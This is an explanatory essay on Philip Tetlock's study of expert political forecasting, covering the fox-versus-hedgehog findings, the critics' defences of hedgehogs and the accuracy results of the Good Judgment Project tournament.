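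Accounts of the study differ on how many forecasts it contains. Tetlock gave 28,000 in a 2007 talk, while Tschoegl and Armstrong give 82,361. The most likely explanation is that the larger number counts each probability separately, so that one answer to a three-option question counts three times. Dividing 82,361 by three gives about 27,454, which is close enough to 28,000 for a talk. Not every question had three options, so the division need not come out even. Nobody seems to have published an explanation of the difference. If this one is right, the study is about a third as large as the larger number suggests, because the three probabilities in an answer are not independent of each other, and any two determine the third.

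### Experts, chimps and trend lines

Tetlock compared the experts with several mechanical forecasters. The crudest, which he called the chimp, gave each of the three possibilities an equal chance. Three others used base rates. Two of these used how often each outcome had occurred in the recent past, one with a narrow set of cases and the other with a wide one. The third used the frequencies from the period the experts were forecasting, which nobody could have known at the time. Cautious and aggressive extrapolation rules assumed that whatever had been happening in a case would continue. The most elaborate forecasters were autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities.

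In the blog post *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a reader of the book lists the approximate results on a combined measure of accuracy, where higher scores are better.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive distributed lag models | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0.00 |
| Base rates from the forecast period itself | 0.00 |
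| Chimp | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Recent base rates, narrow set of cases | −0.025 |
| Recent base rates, wide set of cases | −0.045 |

As a group, the experts did slightly better than chance. Tschoegl and Armstrong write that the experts frequently did worse than chance, while Tetlock and colleagues complain that reviewers often exaggerated how poorly the experts had done. Both can be true, because many individual experts could have scored below chance even though the average was slightly above it.

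The chimp is also harder to beat than it sounds. It gives the three possibilities equal probabilities, and exactly one of them comes true each time, so it is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all, like a forecaster who always states the base rate. An expert who only matches the chimp on a score that combines calibration and discrimination must have had some discrimination to offset his poor calibration. Poor calibration is the easier fault to correct, so such an expert's forecasts could still have been useful to someone who knew how far to discount his confidence.

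A rule that extended the recent trend in each case beat the experts as a group, and also beat the foxes. In Tetlock's figures, the best human forecasters could hardly explain more than 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the statistical models explained 47% on average. In partial defence of the experts, Collins argues that they were filling in a survey with nothing at stake and were unlikely to build a model for every question. But one might have expected specialists to know the trends in the countries they studied already.

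Not every mechanical rule predicted well. Both rules that used recent base rates did worse than the chimp, probably because the years around the end of the Cold War were unlike the years before them. The base rate that matched the experts relied on hindsight.

### Knowing more

Knowledge helped up to a point. Collins stresses that the experts did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, whose forecasts were dreadful. Most accounts of the book leave this comparison out. But experts did no better on their own subjects than the dilettantes, who were also professionals and followed the news. Menand, in *Everybody’s an Expert*, quotes Tetlock's conclusion that "diminishing marginal predictive returns for knowledge" set in disconcertingly quickly, so that a leading area specialist may read an emerging situation no better than an attentive reader of *The New York Times*.

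Tetlock then looked for other differences between good and bad forecasters. Education, years of experience, academic employment and access to classified information made no significant difference. Fame had a mild negative effect. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, a Knowledge at Wharton interview about the 2017 edition, he says that the media flock to confident pundits who can tell a powerful story, and that these pundits forecast less well on average than boring ones who say "on the one hand, on the other hand".

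Specialists generally did poorly, but with one exception they predicted better than generalists which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. This finding comes from side questions asked in 1988 and 1997, which Tetlock and colleagues scored after the last of the 25-year deadlines passed in 2022. Specialists were not better at predicting which borders would change. Borders and countries' nuclear status both seldom change, and the causes of such changes are fairly well known. The researchers admit that the samples were small and the forecasters rushed. They also had no measure of thinking style for these questions, so the results don't show whether foxes keep their advantage over 25 years. The book's main results cover five years at most.

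### Foxes ahead of hedgehogs

The experts' political views hardly affected their accuracy. Liberals did no better than conservatives, and those who thought power drives world politics did no better than those who put more faith in ideals. Tetlock said in his 2007 talk that optimists and pessimists also did equally well, but *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* mentions a weak, statistically significant effect on a "doomster" to "boomster" scale of optimism about human potential. On all three scales, moderates did somewhat better than extremists.

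Thinking style had the strongest correlation with accuracy, significant at the 1% level. Foxes scored better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination, so their advantage did not come merely from giving cautious probabilities.

Foxes forecast better inside their specialty than outside it, while hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter summary, *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that hedgehog experts were notably weak on long-range questions. Extreme political views made little difference to foxes' forecasts but made hedgehogs' forecasts much worse. Tetlock's explanation is roughly that a person with one big idea uses extra knowledge to find more support for it. This would explain why hedgehogs did better on countries they knew less about, but the scores alone do not show that this is what happened.

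Much of the hedgehogs' error came from predicting too much change. All the experts tended to overestimate the chance of change, but hedgehogs did so more. They also gave probabilities of 0% and 100% more often, and their boldest forecasts were wrong more often than right. In his 2007 talk, Tetlock did credit hedgehogs with foreseeing the civil war in Yugoslavia, Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble. He contrasted these with failed predictions of a global depression, a nuclear attack by a developing country and the Dow Jones index reaching 36,000.

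The hedgehogs made different mistakes because they had different big ideas. Suppose one hedgehog gives a government a 90% chance of falling and another gives it 10%. If it falls, they score 0.02 and 1.62 on Brier's scale, an average of 0.82, but the average of their forecasts, 50%, would score 0.5. Similarly, in Tetlock's data, the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, which beat about 70% of foxes.

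Tschoegl, who once forecast the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, found that his fund manager clients wanted to know the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. He and Armstrong suggest, as a rule of thumb, consulting four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog. A hedgehog who drifts towards the consensus is no use for showing the range of outcomes. The arrangement works only if the hedgehogs disagree, because if all the hedgehogs in a field shared one idea, the field's average forecast would be as lopsided as its members' forecasts.

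### Learning from a failed prediction

Tetlock also wanted to know what experts did when they turned out to be wrong. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives an exact standard for how much they should change their minds. To apply it, he needed to know how confident each expert was in their own theory, and how likely they thought an event was if that theory was right and if a rival theory was right.

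Suppose an expert is 80% sure of his theory, under which a certain reform has a 90% chance of going through. Under the rival theory it has only a 30% chance. If the reform fails, his confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.36.

According to Collins, when an outcome surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' theorem required, and hedgehogs by 19%. In this example, the fox would end up 54% sure of his theory and the hedgehog 72% sure. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

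When their predictions were correct, LeCompte reports, hedgehogs moved 80% of the required distance and foxes 60%. Foxes therefore updated too little whether they were right or wrong, while hedgehogs did so mainly when they were wrong. If the expert in the example has one success followed by one failure, with the same probabilities each time, his confidence should fall from 80% to 63% under Bayes' theorem. A typical fox would end at 65%. A typical hedgehog would end at 83%, more confident than when he started, although the evidence on balance had gone against him.

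When Tetlock broke the forecasts down, he found that nearly all the experts, including most of the foxes, had worked out the odds as if their own theory were certainly true. The expert in the example would say 90%, which is the probability if his theory is right. But he gives the rival theory a 20% chance of being right, and the probability under that theory is only 30%, so he should say 78% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78).

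Experts who were wrong had a stock of excuses, and LeCompte lists seven that Tetlock identified:

- The forecast had not been a fair test of the theory.
- An unlikely shock from outside had upset everything.
- The predicted outcome had almost happened.
- It would still happen, only later.
- Politics is hopelessly unpredictable anyway.
- It had been the right mistake, given what was at stake.
- The forecaster was unlucky.

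Any of these can be true, but they are suspicious because people used them so selectively. Collins notes that experts asked for credit when their own predictions had nearly come true, but hardly anyone offered a rival the same allowance. Tetlock adjusted the scores for several of these complaints, and only implausibly generous allowances for near misses closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes.

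Menand reports that, after they knew what had happened, some experts routinely misremembered the probabilities they had given. They recalled their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been and other people's as less accurate. Hedgehogs did this more than foxes.

### Other ways history might have gone

A theory of history implies claims about events that never took place. For example, someone who thinks the Soviet system was bound to collapse must also believe that a different leader in 1985 would not have saved it. Tetlock therefore asked experts to judge "counterfactual" histories, in which some past event turns out differently.

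Hedgehogs were quicker than foxes to dismiss the alternatives that threatened their theories, often as mere whimsy, and less willing to consider them. According to LeCompte, hedgehogs also tended to treat the distant past as determined and the recent past, when they had been making forecasts themselves, as full of accidents. This let them count distant events as support for their theories, because those events had to happen, without counting recent events against them, because those could easily have gone the other way.

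Tetlock found a similar double standard for new evidence. Both foxes and hedgehogs questioned the authenticity of evidence they disliked and the motives behind it, and accepted evidence they liked much more easily. Foxes admitted this with some reluctance, while hedgehogs argued that a challenge to established knowledge deserves extra scrutiny. That argument holds when the knowledge is well established, and a physicist should be much harder to persuade that a perpetual-motion machine works than that it does not. But the forecasting record gives little reason to think that the hedgehogs' theories were well established. Hedgehogs also responded less than foxes to the quality of unwelcome evidence, so their extra scrutiny did little to separate good evidence from bad.

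### Too many scenarios

Tetlock tried scenario exercises on some of his experts, and their forecasts got worse. Companies and governments already used these exercises to make experts imagine more possible futures, which might have helped if closed minds were the problem.

In one exercise, around the time of Quebec's referendum on independence, experts judged how likely Canada was to break up. Their probabilities for this basic question added up to 1, as they should. They then gave probabilities for a set of more detailed paths, with different combinations of election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of ill feeling. These added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for foxes.

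The foxes' skill at seeing how each story might come true made their forecasts less accurate. They gave each story a little more probability than it deserved, and the excess grew with the number of stories. The effect was stronger for experts than for dilettantes, presumably because experts could fill in more details, and stronger for stories of change than for stories in which things stayed the same.

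Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 does not restore the lost accuracy. Suppose a fox initially gives Canada a 20% chance of breaking up. After the exercise, his probabilities for the various paths to a break-up add up to 0.9, and those for the paths to survival add up to 1.1. Rescaled, these totals become 45% and 55%. Canada survived, so his Brier score would have worsened from 0.08 to about 0.4. In Tetlock's study, the exercise reduced the foxes' accuracy to the hedgehogs' level. The hedgehogs' scores did not change, because they dismissed the scenarios that did not suit their theories and returned to their original forecasts.

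Scenarios helped somewhat when experts used them to look back. Imagining other ways events could have turned out partly corrected both groups' memories of their forecasts. But when Tetlock asked for the probabilities of several alternative pasts, the totals again came to well over 1, and the foxes' totals were again the highest.

### Style as a cause

Tetlock measured his experts' thinking styles but could not assign them. The correlation is good evidence that the foxes among these 284 people forecast better, but weaker evidence that their thinking style was the reason. Foxes may also have differed from hedgehogs in intelligence, comfort with probabilities, or the effort they put into the questions.

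Experience, education and access to classified information had no significant relation to accuracy, so they are unlikely to explain why foxes did better. Being on the left or right is also unlikely to explain the gap. But Tetlock tested many characteristics and found one that stood out, so the pattern needed to be tested on new people. The hedgehog-fox scale was later tested this way in a much larger tournament.

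The result might also depend on the questions and the period. Hedgehogs did worse than foxes mainly because they predicted too much change, so the gap would have been smaller if more had changed. The choice of experts also matters. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, notes that Tetlock selected people more for their knowledge of facts than for their command of theory or method. We can therefore learn little from Tetlock's hedgehogs about people whose one big idea is a formal model they have tested.

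The evidence on updating fits the view that thinking style affects accuracy, but differences in updating cannot account for the whole gap between foxes and hedgehogs. A reluctance to learn from failed predictions can only harm later forecasts, so it does not explain why a hedgehog's first forecast would be worse than a fox's. The likelier cause of that is the hedgehogs' habit of giving extreme probabilities and expecting too much change.

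The scenario exercises were the closest Tetlock came to changing how people thought and observing the effect on their forecasts. They do not amount to a test of the fox's style, because imagining many futures is only one part of it, and foxes left to themselves may know when to stop imagining more. But the exercises made the foxes' forecasts worse and did not improve the hedgehogs'. The study therefore gives some reason to trust foxes over hedgehogs, and much less reason to think that a hedgehog would forecast better by trying to think like a fox.

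## Defences of the hedgehog, 2005 to 2011

Tetlock gave the hedgehogs a chapter of his book to defend themselves, and some of their defences were weak. One was that they had never been trying to forecast accurately, because they wanted influence and reporters want a confident soundbite. According to LeCompte, wanting influence had no apparent relation to how hedgehog-like or how accurate an expert was.

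Another defence was that the study's questions did not look far enough ahead. A thinker who has spotted a great irreversible trend might be right about the next fifty years and still be wrong about the next three elections. Collins replies that the hedgehogs believed in different trends, so only a few of them could be right about the long run. The defence therefore fails for hedgehogs as a group. It could still hold for one of them, but the study offers no way to identify which one.

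Better objections came from the book's critics.

### Hard questions and an easy baseline

The economist Bryan Caplan, much of whose research defends experts against the general public, objected within months. In *Tackling Tetlock*, posted on Econlib in December 2005, he admired the study but thought its questions were a biased sample. According to Tetlock's appendix, each question had to pass a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Experts usually find a question dumb when everyone in their field knows the answer. Caplan therefore concluded that experts are overconfident about the matters they disagree on, and that the study gives no reason to doubt what they agree on.

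Two years later he reviewed the book for the journal Critical Review. In a summary of the review, *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, he added that the questions were too easy for the chimp, the baseline that gives every answer an equal chance. Tetlock had divided the possible futures into a few reasonable categories, which ruled out absurd guesses.

An invented case shows how much this can matter. Suppose an expert knows only that a country's growth next year will be between 0% and 5%, with every figure in that range equally likely. Asked whether growth will be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, she should answer 35%, 30% and 35%. Her expected Brier score is 0.665, and the chimp's is 0.667. Now suppose the question covers everything from −50% to +50%, in bands one point wide. She puts 20% on each of five bands and scores 0.80, while the chimp puts 1% on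 each of a hundred bands and scores 0.99. Her lead over the chimp has grown from about 0.002 to 0.19, though she knows no more than before.

Caplan is right about the chimp, but as Collins points out, the more important comparison is with simple trend extrapolation, which beat the experts. Adding easy questions would not have helped the experts much against that baseline, because a trend line does not predict growth of 50% either.

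The objection also does little to defend hedgehogs in particular, because foxes answered the same questions and were measured against the same chimp baseline. LeCompte reports that when Tetlock adjusted the scores for difficulty, both groups improved but the hedgehogs did not catch up.

In a 2010 Critical Review symposium on the book, a related argument was that experts agree about much of public policy, and that problems arise when politicians adopt whichever extreme opinion suits them. This is a fair defence of expertise. But if the reliable views in a field are the ones most of its experts accept, that is a reason to be wary of those at the extremes, where Tetlock found more hedgehogs than foxes.

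### Understanding causes

In July 2011 the online magazine Cato Unbound published an exchange that began with Gardner and Tetlock's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011). The finance economist John Cochrane replied with "In Defense of the Hedgehogs", arguing that Tetlock had tested the wrong kind of forecast.

Tetlock mostly asked what would happen, but Cochrane wrote that economists spend most of their time on conditional forecasts, in which they predict what will follow if some other event or policy occurs. For example, they might predict how much revenue a tax rise will bring in, or how many people will buy health insurance if insurers must charge the sick and the healthy the same price.

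The two kinds of forecast need different knowledge. The gap between long-term and short-term interest rates is a good signal of whether a recession is coming, so a forecaster can use it without knowing why it works. But a government would not prevent the recession by changing the gap, just as it would not make the weekend sunny by forcing a weather forecaster to predict sun. Predicting what a policy will do requires knowing what causes what. Cochrane thought that people who keep to a few principles, such as supply and demand, are better at this, and that people who mix in many perspectives end up "hopelessly muddled".

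His best example was Milton Friedman, who correctly told the American Economic Association in 1968 that continued inflation would not bring unemployment down and would lead to stagflation, in which prices and unemployment are both high. Friedman reasoned from one simple idea and ignored the large computer models of the day.

Cochrane also argued that an economist may understand an event well and still be unable to forecast it, because a good theory can imply that the event is unpredictable. If anyone knew that share prices would rise tomorrow, people would buy today and prices would rise today instead. Likewise, a bank run that people expected tomorrow would happen today.

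This last argument is sound, but it does not excuse Tetlock's hedgehogs. Someone who thinks an event is unpredictable should give it a cautious probability, and the hedgehogs gave probabilities of 0% and 100% more often than anyone else. Cochrane's ideal hedgehog is more modest. Cochrane notes that Friedman issued no quarterly inflation forecasts and opposed attempts to fine-tune the economy. A hedgehog like that would probably have answered Tetlock's questions with probabilities near the base rates and scored more like a fox.

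The Friedman example has the same weakness as Berlin's list of great statesmen, since Cochrane chose it already knowing the outcome. He also conceded that people are even less successful at predicting cause and effect in politics, which was the subject of much of Tetlock's study.

Buturovic (2010), in *Putting political experts to the test*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same results. She agreed that forecasts of a policy's effects are hard to judge, because those effects are hard to know even in retrospect. But she argued that if experts cannot place next year's growth within a broad range, they can hardly know something as difficult as what a policy will do.

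Her inference depends on growth being the simpler matter, which Cochrane would deny. An economist forecasting growth has to allow for everything that might affect it, including wars and bank failures, but to forecast the effect of a tariff he needs to understand only the tariff. A doctor may know that smoking will shorten a patient's life without knowing how long the patient will live. Poor results on Tetlock's questions are therefore only weak evidence against an expert's grasp of causes, but Cochrane offered little besides examples to show that experts have that grasp. One contributor to the symposium asked whether experts are as likely to think like hedgehogs when they explain or diagnose as when they predict, a question that research had not settled.

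### Scoring a conditional forecast

Gardner and Tetlock thought Cochrane's hypothesis deserved a test, but explained in Cato Unbound why testing it would be hard. An economist might forecast that a trillion-dollar stimulus will raise output by 2%. If the legislature then passes a $700 billion package, a third of it in tax cuts, and output falls, the economist can say that this was not the stimulus he had in mind. Tetlock's experts had made this kind of excuse when their forecasts failed.

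They also gave two reasons, neither very strong, for doubting that hedgehogs would do better on such questions. The first was that experts seem no better or worse at predicting changes of policy or regime, which are the usual conditions, than at predicting the results. But someone making a conditional forecast does not have to predict whether the condition will occur.

The other reason was that people judge combinations of events badly. They often rate a dam collapse in California that causes mass drowning as more likely than mass drowning in California from any cause, even though the second includes the first. But a conditional forecast estimates only how likely one event is if another happens. If a dam has a 1% chance of collapsing, and a collapse has a 50% chance of drowning many people, the chance of both is 0.5%, but the right conditional forecast is 50%. The research on combinations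 does suggest that a vivid causal story can make its ending seem too likely, but in Tetlock's scenario exercises, the foxes made this mistake more than the hedgehogs did.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to do the scoring in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011). Researchers could collect many conditional forecasts and score only those whose conditions came true. The drawback is that they would need many more forecasts than they could score. If one condition in five came true, they would have to collect 140,000 forecasts to match the 28,000 in Tetlock's study.

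A further problem would remain even with more forecasts, because governments tend to pass stimulus packages when the economy is already in trouble. A forecaster who knows this can say "if they pass a stimulus, growth will be poor" and be right most of the time, even if every stimulus raises growth. His score would be excellent, but he would have shown only that he knows a correlation, not that he understands what a stimulus does, and Cochrane wanted to exclude that kind of knowledge. The score measures understanding of causes only if something close to chance decides where the policy is tried, as in a randomised trial, and nations rarely adopt policies that way.

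One proposal from the symposium was to simulate large numbers of alternative histories on a computer. Tetlock had thought this promising in theory but impractical. A researcher could run the same country with and without the policy, but someone has to write the simulation's rules, and rival theorists disagree about what those rules are.

Tetlock has since moved some way towards Cochrane. In *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024), he calls it unfair to fault theories of international relations for not producing testable forecasts, because a theory describes what happens when all else is equal, which is almost never the case in world politics. He says that how well a theorist forecasts is weak evidence of whether the theory is true. He still thinks it reasonable to ask for the forecasting record of a theorist who gives policy advice.

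Hanson was less patient and found it suspicious that Cochrane had claimed an advantage for hedgehogs without offering to help design or take part in a study. Gardner and Tetlock could see why a famous expert would not take part. A bad performance would hurt his reputation, and even a good one would probably fall short of what his admirers expected.

### One model, many informants

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita thought that Tetlock's experts had failed because knowing many facts about a place does not teach anyone how to draw inferences from them. In his own method, he first acts "like a fox", as he put it in the Cato Unbound exchange, and asks specialists about each person or group with a stake in a decision: what they want, how much influence they have, how much they care about the issue, and how willing they are to compromise. The specialists do not predict the outcome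 themselves. He then acts like a hedgehog and enters their answers into a single model based on game theory, the mathematics of how people choose when the result depends on one another's choices. The model calculates how the bargaining will end.

Bueno de Mesquita quotes at length Tetlock's doubts about this. Tetlock illustrated one of them with a contest in the *Financial Times*, in which readers had to choose a number from 0 to 100, as close as possible to two-thirds of the average choice. If people choose at random, the average is 50 and the best answer is 33. If everyone works that out, the best answer is 22, and if everyone works that out, it is 15. The reasoning continues down to 0, which is the game-theoretic solution. The real answer was about 18. Bueno de Mesquita replied that readers wanted to win the prize, a trip on Concorde, and that clever ones would have moved away from 0 to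 avoid sharing it with many others. Perhaps they did, but he already knew the result and could fit his explanation to it.

His models have a more impressive record than the contest would suggest. Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, found that an early version got the direction right about 90% of the time. The experts who had supplied its data did equally well on direction, but the model was exactly right about 60% of the time, twice as often as the experts. The questions included who would replace Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed.

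Tetlock answered that beating individual experts is not impressive, because a simple average of their opinions usually beats them too. Bueno de Mesquita considered this the most important challenge and tested his newest model on European Union decisions. He compared its predictions with a weighted average of what each government had initially wanted, giving more weight to governments that were powerful or cared a lot about the decision.

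| Issues | Mean error, game-theory model | Mean error, weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 9 with full data | 8.9% | 11.8% |
| All 162 | 22.8% | 22.5% |

He argues that the smaller set is the fairer test, since most of the other issues involved more cooperation than his model assumes, and none had estimates of how willing each government was to compromise. When he replaced the estimates for the nine issues with an arbitrary middle value, the model's mean error rose to 21.9%, far worse than the weighted average. One theory may therefore beat averaging only when combined with good local knowledge, though nine issues are too few to be sure.

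He also tested the model by using 1980 data alone to predict the level of democracy in about a hundred countries for each year up to 2008. The simplest alternative was to assume that nothing would change. In the 1980s the model's mean error was twice as large as that assumption's (16% against 8%), but from 2001 to 2008 it was smaller (19% against 29%). The model was wrong about whether a country would change in only 8 of 98 cases, while predicting change everywhere would have been wrong in 26.

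These results deserve less weight than real forecasts would, because although the data came from 1980, he introduced the model in 2009, when he knew how the Cold War had ended. He explains the poor results for the 1980s by saying that the model predicted events too early. That may be true, but Tetlock's experts also commonly excused their failed forecasts by saying that "it would still happen, only later".

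Hanson complained that, as far as he knew, Bueno de Mesquita had never entered an open contest in which a wide range of foxes could compete. Bueno de Mesquita replied in Cato Unbound's *The Tests Are Underway* (2011) that in 2003 he had won a US defence agency's contest among about six quantitative methods for predicting al Qaeda's tactics and targets. He had also put his software online, free for academic use. Hanson welcomed this but suspected that all six methods were hedgehog methods, in which case the contest had not tested whether foxes would have done as well. Gardner and Tetlock then asked for a contest with a neutral referee, public data and the strongest possible rivals, including the average forecast of the experts who supplied the model's inputs. Bueno de Mesquita said he would be happy to take part.

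Even if the method works, it is an odd defence of hedgehogs as people, because anyone can follow the procedure. Hundreds of scholars and students have signed up to use the software, and some of them are presumably foxes. Tetlock had also already found that formal statistical models outperform both types of expert.

### Rare shocks and false alarms

Gardner and Tetlock had opened the exchange by saying that, as far as they knew, no published forecast for 2011 had included any of the three biggest events of the year's first six months: the Arab uprisings, the Japanese tsunami and the killing of Osama bin Laden. Bueno de Mesquita replied that in May 2010 he had told an investment group that Hosni Mubarak's regime in Egypt faced replacement within a year. Mubarak fell in February 2011.

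Gardner and Tetlock found a defence based on hits of this kind more plausible than Cochrane's. When growth collapses or two countries suddenly come close to war, some hedgehog has usually predicted it, while the foxes, who Gardner and Tetlock suggested might be better called "chickens" here, have made cautious forecasts. But hedgehogs also have a high rate of false alarms. Whether the hits justify the false alarms is a value judgement that a Brier score cannot settle, because it gives the same penalty for missing a war as for predicting one that doesn't happen.

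*Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes the trade-off with signal detection theory. Analysts who must judge which authoritarian regimes are unstable will make mistakes, because some stable regimes look shaky and some shaky ones look stable, but they can choose which kind of mistake to make more often. An analyst who warns at the slightest sign of trouble will catch most of the collapses but raise many false alarms. One who waits for overwhelming evidence will miss more collapses but raise fewer false alarms. Two analysts who are equally good at telling the regimes apart can therefore have very different records.

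Tetlock and Mellers feared that critics were pushing American intelligence agencies back and forth between these positions. Critics blamed the agencies first for missing the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then for wrongly concluding that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An agency does not get better at forecasting by changing how readily it issues warnings.

An invented example shows how a hedgehog could have a worse Brier score than a fox and still be more useful. Of 100 possible shocks, 5 will occur. The fox gives each of the 100 a 5% chance. The hedgehog gives 20 of them a 60% chance, including 4 of the 5 that occur, and gives the other 80 a 5% chance.

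A client uses these forecasts to decide when to take precautions. A shock that catches him unprepared costs 10, a needless precaution costs 1, and a precaution that proves necessary costs nothing. If the chance of a shock is p, doing nothing costs 10p on average and preparing costs 1 − p, so he should prepare when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. With the fox's forecasts, the client never prepares, and 5 shocks cost him 50. With the hedgehog's, he prepares 20 times, 16 of them needlessly, and misses one shock, for a total cost of 26.

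| Forecaster | Mean Brier score | Cost to the client |
|---|---|---|
| Fox: 5% for everything | 0.095 | 50 |
| Hedgehog: 60% for 20 shocks, 5% for the rest | 0.150 | 26 |
| Hedgehog with his 60% restated as 20% | 0.086 | 26 |
| Cautious forecaster: 15% for the same 20 shocks, 5% for the rest | 0.087 | 26 |

The hedgehog is useful here because he can partly tell which shocks are coming, and his boldness adds nothing. The client would do just as well if the hedgehog said 20%, which is how often his warnings come true, and his Brier score would then also beat the fox's. The cautious forecaster never goes above 15% and is worth exactly as much to this client.

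The advantage also depends on the costs. If a missed shock costs less than 4 times as much as a needless precaution, the fox's client does better. If it costs more than 19 times as much, even a 5% chance justifies preparing, so both clients prepare for everything and the forecasts make no difference.

Exaggeration can do harm when clients have different losses at stake. Suppose a missed shock is no worse for another client than a needless precaution, so he should prepare only if the chance is above 50%. If the hedgehog tells him 60%, he prepares for 20 shocks and loses 17. If the hedgehog tells him 20%, he prepares for none and loses 5. A forecaster who inflates a probability because the event would be terrible makes the client's decision for him, and may not know what the client stands to lose.

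Tschoegl and Armstrong offer a practical argument for hedgehogs. In Tschoegl's experience, clients ignore a forecaster who says something is unlikely but worth considering. They also cite experiments in which sincere dissenters made a group think harder about opposing arguments than devil's advocates did. A hedgehog who sincerely puts the chance of a danger at 60% may therefore get clients to take it seriously when a forecaster who honestly says 20% would not, though this works best before clients notice the hedgehog's false alarms.

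The example shows only that such a hedgehog is possible. Its hedgehog can discriminate between shocks and its fox cannot do so at all, whereas Tetlock's hedgehogs were worse than his foxes at both discrimination and calibration. Tetlock also tested whether the hedgehogs' hits made up for their misses. He gave extra credit for extreme forecasts that came true, but LeCompte reports that no reasonable amount of it closed the gap with the foxes. Allowing for the excuse of "the right mistake" did not close it either. Most of his questions were about ordinary political and economic change, so he could have missed a talent that appeared only before rare disasters. But the hedgehogs' defenders offered only a handful of famous hits as evidence of that talent, with no count of the misses.

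## The Good Judgment Project and later tests of the fox advantage

In July 2011, Gardner and Tetlock asked for a contest with a neutral referee and strong rivals. Two months later, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a large forecasting tournament roughly of that kind, which ran for four years. IARPA was responding to a National Academy of Sciences report that stressed the need to track the accuracy of intelligence analysts' forecasts. The tournament was meant to improve intelligence analysis rather than to settle the argument over foxes and hedgehogs.

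Five research teams competed, and IARPA chose the questions. Each team could recruit and train forecasters however it liked, but its predictions were due at 9 a.m. every day, according to The Atlantic's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). Tetlock and his wife, the psychologist Barbara Mellers, ran the team called the Good Judgment Project, which beat the other four in each of the first two years.

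### Volunteers, training and teams

The project recruited forecasters through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. Participants needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of tests on reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. In *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues analysed the first two years, using the 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. Together, they made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions.

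The questions stayed open for 109 days on average. One was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January 9 and April 1, 2012, and another was who would win Taiwan's presidential election. Forecasters could revise their probabilities until a question closed, and they saw their own Brier scores throughout. They averaged 0.30 on Brier's original scale, while giving every answer an equal chance would have scored 0.53. This was a much larger lead over chance than Tetlock's experts had, but the volunteers forecast over shorter periods and could change their answers as news came in.

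In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to training in probability, training in imagining scenarios, or no training. They also randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see the crowd's forecasts, or to work in online teams of about 15. Tetlock could never assign his experts a thinking style, but random assignment to training and teams let the researchers be fairly confident that these caused the differences in accuracy.

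The project dropped scenario training after one year, and probability training worked best. It taught people to look for comparable past cases and persistent trends, average several estimates, and use statistical models where good ones existed. It also warned them against wishful thinking and clinging to old beliefs. A person with one big idea could follow nearly all of this, though some of it sounds like advice to be a fox.

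### Which forecasters were accurate

The researchers correlated each measure with people's Brier scores, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions they answered. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Lower Brier scores are better, so a negative correlation means that people who scored higher on a measure tended to be more accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with error |
|---|---|
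| Updating (forecasts made per question) | −0.49 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | −0.30 |
| Pattern-reasoning test | −0.23 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | −0.18 and −0.20 |
| Training in probability | −0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 |
| Hedgehog score | +0.09 |
| Need for closure | +0.03 |

Updating has the strongest correlation with accuracy, partly because someone who revises a forecast in the last week of a question knows more than someone who answered in the first week and never revised the answer. When the researchers looked only at each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating disappeared, but the effects of intelligence, knowledge, training and teams remained strong.

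Accuracy was also a stable trait. The researchers picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed, and the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years. The gap would have disappeared if the early results had been luck.

After each season the project named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them in elite teams, as Kokotajlo (2019) describes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues (2015) report that superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two more years, although people chosen for an exceptional year would be expected to do somewhat worse the next, because some of them had been lucky. They concluded that superforecasters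 are "partly discovered and partly created". The researchers left the elite teams out of the correlations above because those teams worked under different conditions from everyone else, but including them did not change the results.

### The hedgehog score

Hedgehogs did worse than foxes, as expected from Tetlock's earlier study, but the correlation between thinking style and accuracy was 0.09, which accounts for only 0.8% of the variation in accuracy. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone who picks two of these forecasters at random and bets that the foxier one is more accurate will win about 53 times out of 100. If he bets on the one who updates more often, he will win about 66 times.

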